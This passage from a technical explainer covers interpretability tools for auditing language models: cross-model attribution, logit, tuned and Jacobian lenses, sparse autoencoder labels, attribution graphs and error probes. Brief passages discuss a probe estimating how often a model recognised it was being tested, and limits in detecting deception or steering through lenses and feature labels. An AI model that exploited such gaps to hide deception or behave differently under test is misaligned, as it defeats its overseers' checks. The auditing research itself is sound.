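The DBSA results cast doubt on another way to avoid these queries, which is to run an attribution tool on an open model and assume that a closed one relies on the same words. Rauba and colleagues ranked the words of the clinical prompt by importance for seven models. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44, though noise in the scores would also lower these correlations.

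Chlenski and colleagues tested the assumption on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main dataset was BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage. For each pair of models, they measured agreement on predictions by comparing the models' log-odds of "yes" versus "no", and agreement on importance by removing one sentence or word at a time and comparing how much those log-odds changed. The table gives the median r², which is the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's.

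| Prompts and parts removed | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on importance |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All prompts, single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Correct answer "true", sentences | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false", sentences | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True" and both models right, sentences | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False" and both models right, sentences | 0.197 | 0.508 |

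Models that gave similar answers often relied on different parts of the prompt, especially at the level of single words. Noise does not explain the gap for sentences, since repeated measurements put the highest achievable agreement at 0.913 or more. But the first row overstates agreement on predictions, because two models that can both tell true from false will have correlated log-odds even if they disagree about which true statements are clearer. Within each group, the gap nearly closes, and it reverses when both models are right. Chlenski and colleagues caution that this last comparison uses a selected subset of prompts.

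Similar internals were no guarantee either. Average attention patterns had a median r² of 0.904 between open models, far above the agreement on importance.

Qwen 2.5-14B worked best as a substitute for GPT-4o when one sentence strongly supported the answer. In the third of prompts with the strongest support, Qwen identified the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for simple word overlap and 29% for chance. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%. Selecting prompts where Qwen was more confident, as measured by log-odds, did not raise the rate.

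These results cover tasks with a fixed set of answers, and agreement may differ for free text. Before using an open model's highlights as evidence about a closed model, an auditor should remove the same sentences from a sample of prompts in both models and compare the effects. For single words, the low agreement on BoolQ is a strong reason to test the closed model itself.

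## Reading a model's predictions layer by layer

Attribution scores link the words of a prompt to an answer without showing what happens in the layers between them. A lens shows some of this by converting the activation at one layer and token position into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. An auditor with a model's weights can use these lists to follow a prediction through the layers. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens each do the conversion differently, so they can produce different lists from the same activation.

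### The logit lens

A model normally applies its unembedding only to the last activation. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it to an earlier one. For the activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ, it computes

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final layer normalisation. The lens needs no training. Its output is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers.

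For the toy model above, which has no layer normalisation, the logit lens gives these probabilities at the position of "is":

| Activation | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | "Melbourne" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, −1) | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.920 |
| After layer 1 (1.5, 0) | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.069 | 0.310 |
| After layer 2 (2, 1) | 0.696 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.013 |

"Canberra" ranks near the bottom at first, ties with "Sydney" and "a" after layer 1, and ranks first after layer 2. At the last layer, the lens performs the same computation as the model, so the last row is the model's actual output. The earlier rows show what the unembedding can extract from an activation, but not whether later layers use that information.

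### The grid of layers and tokens

Display tools repeat this calculation for every layer and token position and arrange the results in a grid. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source viewer of this kind for people who may not program. Each column is a token position and each row is a layer, with the first layer at the bottom. Each cell contains the most probable token, and a darker blue means a higher probability. A column runs upwards from the input token at that position to the model's prediction for the next token. A vertical line separates the prompt from the generated text.

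The user can instead colour the cells by entropy, or by how much the attention module or the MLP contributed at that layer. The user can also decode only what one module added, which is useful when the full activation hides it.

InTraVisTo's default decoder is a variant of the logit lens. In models such as Llama and Mistral, the matrix that turns tokens into embeddings differs from the unembedding, and early activations are still close to the input embeddings. The tool therefore blends the two matrices according to depth. For layer ℓ of L, the blend is

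W_ℓ = (1 − ℓ/L) · W_in + (ℓ/L) · W_out

At layer 8 of 32, the decoder is three-quarters input embedding and one-quarter unembedding. A word in the lower rows may therefore come from the input, and an auditor should not mistake it for an early prediction.

In the main example, Brunello and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to reverse the number 13843234. It wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping an 8 and a 3. In the grid, the wrong 3 became probable about one layer later than the correct digits, and its probability stayed lower. In the fourth-to-last layer, the MLP's own output decoded to "8", the correct digit. Brunello and colleagues suggest that the model computed the right digit but failed to carry it forward.

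They then used the tool's injection function, which replaces the part of an activation that lies along one token's embedding with the same amount of another's:

h′ = h + (h · e_old)(e_new − e_old)

With "3" as the old token and "8" as the new one, the model wrote 432348313. The two digits were now in the right order, but the answer had an extra 3 at the end. The test shows that the activation at that point affects the answer. It is weaker evidence that a lost "8" caused the original mistake, because inserting an "8" could produce an 8 in the answer whatever had caused the mistake. The paper reports no user study.

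### Why the logit lens fails in earlier layers

The unembedding is suited to the last layer's format, but earlier layers may store the same information differently. Suppose the toy model's first layer reversed the sign of the second number in each activation, and its second layer restored it. The first layer's activation (2, −1) would then hold the same information as (2, 1), but the logit lens would give "a" a probability of 0.93 and "Canberra" only 0.02.

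In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) measured how deep in a model the logit lens starts to work. The experiments covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a verb's past tense, on six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The lens succeeded if the right token was among its ten most probable. Where it could decode a task at all, its success rate mostly first reached 10% between layers 22 and 36 and peaked between layers 28 and 42. These models have 32 or 42 layers, so the success rate usually stayed below 10% for most of their depth.

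Accuracy may be low in early layers because the answer is there in a format the unembedding cannot decode, or because the model has not computed it yet. The tokens the lens shows instead suggest that the format is at least part of the cause. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) sorted the lens's top predictions by how common each token is in Wikipedia. In early layers, most fell outside the 1,000 most common tokens. There are tens of thousands of those rarer tokens, so a meaningless reading will usually produce one of them.

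### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a translation step before the unembedding:

q_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ are specific to layer ℓ. To find them, researchers run the model on a large amount of text and adjust them until the lens's predictions come as close as possible to the model's final ones. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

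KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p is the model's final distribution and q is the lens's. In the toy model, the divergence between the final output and the logit lens's prediction after layer 1 is 0.45. If layer 1 reversed the sign of the second number, a tuned lens could learn to reverse it back, and (2, −1) would correctly decode to "Canberra".

The tuned lens requires separate training for each model and layer. Brunello and colleagues left it out of InTraVisTo partly because it would have limited the tool to models with a trained lens.

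Measurements of how much the translation helps are mixed. Nadaf tested it on 14 combinations of model and task where the logit lens found the answer less than 10% of the time at every layer. The translation raised the rate above 10% in one combination, from 4.7% to 12.8%. In the other 13, the rate fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points.

Nadaf used a simplified tuned lens, which can rescale and shift each number in the activation but cannot mix them. It also learned to reproduce the final activation instead of the final probabilities. A standard tuned lens might have done better. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a clearer gain. In the middle layers, the outputs of the model's units made no sense when read through the raw unembedding, and a tuned lens revealed the computation behind a prediction several layers earlier. But Oskin built that model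 to have easily interpreted units, so an ordinary model may behave differently.

### Predictions that appear too early

Training a lens to match the final output creates the opposite fault. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the country where koalas live is" by first working out "Australia" and then "Canberra". The tuned lens's training data would include many activations that represent Australia in a sentence about capitals, and the final output for these would usually be "Canberra". The lens could therefore learn to show "Canberra" at a layer where the model had only identified the country, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had already reached its answer.

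In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output on prompts where the model had to compute something without writing it down. They considered it less useful than the logit lens for following such a computation. An independent test would be valuable, because Gurnee and colleagues developed a competing lens and Barez and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim.

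Gupta and colleagues tested a related suspicion about the first few layers. They used a published tuned lens for Pythia-6.9B and found that more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer came from the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Around 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. They interpret the early predictions as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered enough context. The other explanation is that KL training gives frequent tokens more weight, so the lens learned to translate only those.

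Their most direct check was to retrain the lens while cutting the contribution of "the" to the training error by a factor of 1,000. In their results for Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. They also argue that a bias from training should affect every layer, whereas frequent tokens dominated only the early ones. Finally, they found that each token's average probability at early layers matched its average at the last layer.

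The retraining makes a simple frequency bias unlikely, but it covers only one token. The other two results leave the question open. If an activation contained no information about the next token, the best a trained lens could do is output the average token frequencies. It would then favour "the" in early layers and match the final averages, whether or not the model itself was making a prediction. "The" at layer 1 is therefore best read as a sign that the lens cannot yet extract anything more specific. None of these checks covers the skipping ahead that Gurnee and colleagues describe.

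Gupta and colleagues checked the tuned lens's results for the middle layers with activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. On multiple-choice questions, the lens had shown the valid options (A, B, C and D) rising to the top by about halfway through the model, after which their order kept changing. The researchers then replaced an activation from a multiple-choice question with one from a task about the sentiment of a text. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but from a certain layer on, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, that layer matched the one where the lens had shown the valid options reaching the top. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the change too late because near-misses such as "neutral" and lower-case letters displaced the exact options from the top ranks.

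This supports using the tuned lens to see roughly when a model has narrowed its answer to a set of options. The lens's ranking of those options is less reliable. On the sentiment task, Pythia's intermediate predictions favoured "positive" on average until the very end, and on multiple-choice questions they leaned towards "A". So if the prediction for a single text changes from "positive" at layer 20 to "negative" at the last layer, that does not show that the model suppressed its real answer. An auditor needs to know how often the same change occurs on ordinary prompts.

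The layer at which a prediction emerges also depends on the kind of token. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, words such as "the" became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. In Pythia's three-token answers to factual questions, the first token appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once a model has written "New", it needs few layers to produce "York". To find out when a model settled on a name, an auditor should therefore look at the column that predicts the name's first token.

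### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens measures how changes in an activation affect what the model writes. If the second number in a middle-layer activation rises slightly, the model's remaining layers pass on the change, and every number in the final activation may rise or fall as a result. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. It differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

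J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over 1,000 prompts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. The lens then computes

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the toy model with the reversed sign, raising the second number slightly might lower its final value by 1.2 times as much on one prompt and 0.8 times as much on another. The average effect is −1, so J would turn (2, −1) into (2, 1) and the lens would show "Canberra". Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves the numbers unchanged, gives the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the method is not trained to match the model's final predictions. It needs gradients, and therefore access to the weights.

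Because the average includes later positions, the list contains words that the activation makes more likely at the current position or later in the text. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to calculate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly. From lower to higher layers, the lens at the "ook" in "crookedly" showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers "edly", the end of the word being copied. Neither the intermediate result nor the answer appeared in the model's output.

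The display shows the top token for each layer and position in a table. Users can pin a word, such as "nine", to see a heatmap of its rank in every cell, or select a position to see the full token lists for all layers there. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, hosts Jacobian lens readouts for open models.

According to Barez and colleagues, decoded concepts are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Below that range the lists of decoded concepts are mostly noise, and above it they reduce to the next output token. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last several layers but differ in earlier ones, where only the Jacobian lens gives readable results. They still call the logit lens "quite useful in practice", though less reliable in earlier layers. An auditor can start with the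 logit lens, since it takes almost no compute, and compute the Jacobian lens if the middle layers are unreadable.

A word can appear in the list without being part of the model's plan. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept while copying a text, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when models were told to think about it, but more often than when they were given no instruction. Mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as often as asking the model to focus on it. If an auditor's prompt contains the word "deceive", finding "deceive" in the lens is therefore weak evidence of deception.

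### Swapping one concept for another

Each vocabulary token has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to test whether the lens's readings affect behaviour. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's readings. They swapped the activation's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions and left the rest unchanged. The model then said "Rugby".

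They repeated this across 14 categories, choosing replacement words that had not been among the model's ten most probable answers. To test whether other directions would work as well, they also derived a vector for each concept without the lens, by recording the activation before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into the part that a combination of 16 lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. They scaled all the changes to the same size.

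| What they swapped | Share of trials in which the new word reached the top five |
|---|---|
| Directions from the Jacobian lens | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector that lens directions reproduce | 59% |
| The remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The part that worked accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. The remainder succeeded 5% of the time, and this rate fell to zero when the researchers also stopped the remainder from changing the lens readings in later layers.

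The lens finds directions that make the model more likely to write particular words, so pushing along them should change which word it writes. This explains some of the result. A second experiment is harder to explain that way, because the added direction affected the answer to a particular question without forcing the word out at the first opportunity. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added the direction for "lightning" while it was reading the prompt, and asked what it detected. The model didn't write "lightning" until the point in its reply where it named the thought. It reported the added concept in most trials.

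These experiments used Claude models, whose activations outsiders cannot read, so other researchers can test the method only on open models. Barez and colleagues describe the lens in their survey but do not replicate it. They consider it better suited than the other lenses to multi-step tasks, again based on evidence from Gurnee and colleagues. They also value being able to use its directions for steering.

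Their main criticism is that the lens shows only single tokens. If a tokenizer splits "photoperiodism", a plant's response to day length, and the lens shows "photo", the reader can't tell whether the model is representing plants or pictures. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose extensions for longer words and phrases. Activation verbalizers avoid it by describing activations in sentences.

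### When a lens shows nothing

Information may still be present in a model when an auditor can't find the suspicious word in the grid, as Nadaf's experiments with function vectors show. A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task when added to its activations. Nadaf obtained one for naming capitals by averaging the final-token activation over 15 prompts that contained worked examples, then subtracting the average over 15 prompts without examples. Nadaf then multiplied the vector by a strength between 0.5 and 5 and added it to the model's activations on new prompts.

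On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector at layer 4 produced the right capital in 88.0% of cases. Even at its best layer, the logit lens found the answer among its top ten tokens in only 5.6% of cases. The simplified tuned lens also scored 5.6%. Nadaf then trained a small neural network as a probe to see whether a more flexible decoder could find the answer.

| Model and task | Steering | Logit lens | Simplified tuned lens | Neural-network probe |
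|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a country's capital | 0.880 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.396 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, a word's first letter | 0.960 | 0.047 | 0.128 | 0.493 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct, a word's first letter | 1.00 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.912 |

In the last row, the activations contained nearly all the answers, but in a form that neither lens could decode. A flexible probe can also score well by learning which answers are common, so Nadaf trained a second probe on shuffled answers as a control. For the first letters in Gemma, the control reached only 0.346. For the colours of objects, the control did at least as well as the real probe, so the real probe's scores of 0.82 to 0.88 are not evidence that the activations contained the colours.

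The logit lens passed Nadaf's 10% threshold in 61 of the 72 combinations of model and task. It failed in the other 11, but steering still worked in ten of them, and the probe recovered the answer in five of those ten.

The gap between 0.880 and 0.056 probably exaggerates how much the lenses missed. The paper elsewhere reports a steering accuracy of 0.665 for the same model and task, and the lens figures come from runs without steering, in which the model may not have been about to name a capital. With steering, the logit lens still reached at most 0.078, but the scoring may explain part of that. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens had to show the answer's first token immediately. The logit lens at the last layer is the model's own prediction, so if the steered model is usually right but the capital is still missing from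 the top ten there, the model may be writing another word first, such as "the".

Nadaf concludes that a function vector carries an instruction such as "name the capital" rather than the answer. This makes sense, because the same vector works for every country. An auditor therefore can't judge a steering vector by decoding it. Even vectors with an accuracy above 0.90 decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and on average at most 3.5% of their top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. A lens also won't reliably reveal that someone is steering a model. Steering barely changed the lens's readings in the Llama and Gemma cases where the lens had failed, but in the instruction-tuned Mistral model it raised the lens's score for the colours of objects from 0.012 to 0.918.

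The Jacobian lens can also miss information that a model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude used the grammatical category to supply an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The lens's directions capture at most 10% of the variance in an activation.

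Some concepts may have no suitable word. In Oskin's model, most units in the MLP layers responded selectively to something in the text, but only about half of them had outputs that decoded to a recognisable category of words. The rest tended to represent abstract concepts.

If a lens doesn't show a piece of information, an auditor can try the lens on prompts where the model clearly uses that information before concluding that it is absent. If the lens misses it there too, the original result is weak evidence of absence. A probe trained on that specific property, or an intervention that changes it, is then a better test.

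## Feature dashboards and trained probes

A lens can only show concepts that have a token in the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of directions from a model's activations, and researchers then describe each direction in words. To build a probe, an auditor chooses a property, such as a false answer, and trains a classifier to detect it.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

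A single number in an activation rarely represents just one concept, because models represent more concepts than an activation has numbers. Sparse autoencoders are based on the hypothesis that each activation is roughly the sum of a few directions from a much longer list, called a dictionary.

The autoencoder has two parts. For an activation h, the encoder computes a strength for each feature:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

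ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

ĥ = b_dec + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Researchers train both parts on activations from a large amount of text to minimise the average of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Every direction has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without reducing the number of active features.

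A dictionary for two-number activations might contain "city" (1, 0), "government" (0, 1) and "capital city" (0.8, 0.6). The activation (4, 3) equals 4 × "city" plus 3 × "government", but it also equals 5 × "capital city". Both rebuild it perfectly, but the first has a penalty of 7λ and the second 5λ, so training favours "capital city" alone. If λ is 0.4, training also favours a strength of 4.8, with a total loss of 1.96, over the correct strength of 5, with a total loss of 2. This effect, called shrinkage, makes features look weaker than they are. Top-k autoencoders avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

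### From a direction to a labelled feature

Training produces thousands of numbered but unnamed features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline to name them, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they marked the active tokens in 40 passages of 32 tokens, listed their activation strengths, and asked Llama 3.1 70B for a short description.

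One feature was active in passages containing "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The label based on these passages describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A dashboard such as Neuronpedia's shows a label like this beside the feature's strongest examples. When an auditor enters new text, the software runs the model and shades each token according to the feature's strength there. The label is a stored summary of earlier examples, so it doesn't change with the new text, and the software doesn't check whether it fits.

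The choice of sample text affects which features appear active. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the web sample, but only 1% were never active in text closer to the training data. An empty feature page may therefore mean only that the sample lacked text that activates the feature.

Testing a feature's label can cost more than writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports costs of about $5 to write labels for 540 features and $45 to score them.

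### Where labels mislead

A feature's strongest examples are usually its clearest. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that the top tenth of a feature's activations were easier to tell apart from inactive text than weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples fit those examples well but miss much of the rest, while labels based on examples of all strengths can become too broad to be useful. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that appears to mean "God" but could also be active on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Faint shading is therefore weak evidence that the labelled concept is present.

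Some labels are wrong even for strong activations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested labels by generating new texts that matched them. Texts written to fit the label "web development instructions" didn't activate the feature, because the feature responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these two cases to show the advantage of its labelling method, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

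A label can also describe only part of what a feature responds to. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles. If the label were based only on examples about Socrates, an auditor would misread the shading on "Los Angeles" in a text about California.

One test of real labels gives a language model a feature's label and three texts on which the feature has low, medium and high activation. The model must order the texts by activation, and guessing would be right one time in six. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the order was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of total activation, which account for most of it, and 64.1% for the others. Labels were thus slightly less accurate for the first group, though two of the seven autoencoder designs did not show this difference.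 Even for the other features, the model got more than a third of the questions wrong.

A dictionary can also split one direction between several features. In an autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Yet adding one feature's direction had almost the same effect on the model's output as adding the other's. An auditor who watched only one would miss most of the places where the other was active.

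Zhang and Wang argue that a dictionary with too few features must either leave out some concepts or combine several in one feature. A specific feature can also activate in place of a general one, which researchers call feature absorption. In the invented dictionary, a text about Canberra would activate "capital city" and leave "city" at zero. If a search of the labels for "deception" finds nothing, the model may still represent deception. The relevant feature may have another label, or the autoencoder may not have learned one.

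Most labels describe the text that activates a feature, which may differ from the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple description.

### How researchers score labels

Most scoring methods ask a language model to predict a feature's activity from its label. In simulation, the model estimates how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. In detection, it picks out the passages on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the label. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label that names the right token but not its context can score well in fuzzing but worse in detection, so it helps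 to use both.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* compared these scores with human judgement on 56 features. People saw a set of passages and had to find the one on which the feature was inactive. Their success correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69 and with detection scores at 0.50.

A high score can overstate how well a label predicts a feature's activity. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) uses 14 passages per feature, 10 of them random. Since most features are inactive on most text, a scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time without reading the label.

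Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a stronger shortcut in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 random GPT-2 features. The pipeline had cut each active passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so that point fell on the centre token in 91.3% of cases. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

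Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. With random marks on the inactive passages instead, the rule still scored 0.880, although it no longer beat the language models in significantly more than half of the runs. The models don't seem to have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer.

Chen cut passages at random points to remove the position cue and ran simulation tests on 49 features. The two scorers were Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed options, and an open model with 8 billion parameters.

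| Prediction based on | Correlation with real strengths |
|---|---|
| Jev with the correct labels | 0.331 |
| Jev with shuffled labels | 0.013 |
| Open 8B model with the correct labels | 0.194 |
| Open 8B model with shuffled labels | 0.019 |
| The best rule using token position alone | 0.015 |

The labels contain information about the features, but a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only 11% of the variation in strength. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best result possible without the label. Good scores also don't prove that a feature reflects something the model learned, since autoencoders trained on random models can also produce features with good scores.

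### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features influence each other and the model's output for a single prompt. Many of these graphs use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives a "replacement model" whose intermediate steps are labelled features.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the parts of such a graph. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the features active at each layer and position, and the output logits. Its edges show how strongly one node contributes to another. For two features, *CLT-Forge* (2026) gives the weight of an edge as

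a = fᵀ J g

Here f is the direction the earlier feature writes, g is the direction the later feature's encoder responds to, and the Jacobian J describes how a change passes from the earlier feature to the later one. If f is (0.8, 0.6), g is (1, 0.5) and J leaves the numbers unchanged, then a is 1.1, so each unit of the earlier feature's strength adds 1.1 to the later feature's input.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that the software treats attention, normalisation and the MLPs' nonlinear steps as constants when it computes J. The edges therefore describe the effects of small changes around one prompt, and a different prompt needs a new graph.

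The full graph is too large to read, so tools remove weak nodes and edges. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) kept the features that together accounted for 80% of the effect on the final logit, and the edges that accounted for 95%.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines two scores, available in Neuronpedia, for how much a simplified graph covers. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through the features the user has grouped. The completeness score is the share of the graph's incoming edges that start at those features, weighted by their influence on the output. Both scores apply to a single graph, so an auditor should report them with it. Because they measure influence inside the replacement model, even a perfect score would not prove that the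 original model reached its answer in the same way.

Like Ferrando and Voita's graphs, an attribution graph that holds attention constant can't explain why the model attended to a particular word. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds that nobody can compute a model's output from an attribution graph alone. The edges show how strongly one node influenced another, but not the function that connects them.

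The same paper warns that gradients underestimate the effect of removing a node when its influence passes through a saturated attention head, one whose weight is almost entirely on one token. Suppose a head can read two tokens and scores "Australia" 8 points above the other, which gives "Australia" a weight of 0.9997. Reducing the difference to 7 points lowers the weight only to 0.9991, so the gradient is close to zero, even though reducing the difference to zero would lower the weight to 0.5.

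### From labelled examples to a score on each token

A linear probe needs no dictionary, only examples of the property the auditor wants to detect. To build one for false answers, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Collect answers from the model and label each one true or false.
2. Run the model on them and record the activation at one layer and one position, such as the last token.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that make p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))) high for false answers and low for true ones.
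4. Test the probe on labelled answers that played no part in training.
5. Compute p at every token of a new text and colour the tokens by it.

A simple way to find w is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. If false answers average (1, 2) and true ones (2, 1), w is (−1, 1), and setting b to 0 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. A token with activation (1, 3) then gets a p of 0.88, and one with (2, 1.5) gets 0.38.

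The colours suggest more precision than the training data supports. The labels in step 1 apply to whole answers, so a high score on one token doesn't mean that token is the false one. The activation at a comma, for example, contains information about everything before it, so the score may rise there because of an error several words earlier. An auditor who wants to locate errors needs training labels for individual tokens or claims.

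Developers already use probes in safety tests. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used one to estimate that its model Mythos recognised it was in a test between 8% and 17% of the time. Such estimates depend on the examples used to train the probe. A probe for "cat" trained on texts about pets may miss cats in biology texts or metaphors, and abstract properties such as dishonesty probably take even more forms. If the property is rare, even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms.

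### Predicting wrong answers from activations

A probe for errors is worth the extra access only if it does better than token probabilities. Gulati and Wunder compared the two on three open models that solved maths problems and then judged their own answers. The baseline was the probability of "yes" in the verdict. The probe used the outputs of 32 attention heads at the position of that verdict. It averaged the scores of five small neural networks, which can learn more complex patterns than a linear probe.

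The table shows how well each score ranked the answers, and how many wrong answers a reviewer would catch by checking the 5% with the lowest scores. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| Model and questions | Answers that were wrong | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, probe | Errors caught, token probability | Errors caught, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26% | 49% |
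| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8% | 10% |

Gemma made about 80 errors on the 1,319 GSM8K problems. A reviewer who checked 66 answers would catch about 39 of those errors by using the probe to choose which answers to check, and 21 by using token probability. For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe caught more errors than token probability even though its AUROC was no better. AUROC reflects performance across any number of answers reviewed, including numbers that few auditors would have time to check.

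The 10% in the last row is about as high as it could be. Half of Llama's answers were wrong, so checking 5% of the answers could catch at most about a tenth of the errors. Nearly every answer the probe selected must therefore have been wrong.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the baseline used none. Gulati and Wunder say that a fairer test would compare the probe with a classifier trained on token probabilities and other visible features, using the same labels. They also can't tell whether the probe detects errors or the model's own belief that an answer is wrong. If it detects belief, it would miss wrong answers that the model believes are correct.

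Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, tried to predict errors from the activation at the first token of the answer, before the model had written the rest. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, for six open models. On trivia questions, the classifiers were right 68–79% of the time, using the best layer for each model. Always guessing the more common outcome was right 57–74% of the time. The benefit varied widely between models, with accuracy rising from 57% to 78% for Qwen 2.5 7B but only from 74% to 79% for Gemma 2 9B. For Llama 3 8B, asking the model how confident it was predicted errors more accurately than the classifier did (79% against 76%).

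In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used a lens to compute the entropy, the log-probability of the written token and similar measures at every layer. For all six models, classifiers that used the earlier layers had a higher AUROC than those limited to the last layer, where the lens shows the model's own output. This is close to a comparison with plain token probability, which they did not use as a separate baseline. The last layer's entropy and log-probability were still the most important individual measures. The activations therefore seem to add information to token probabilities, though the earlier layers also gave the classifiers many more measures to learn from.

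### Probes and features on the same tasks

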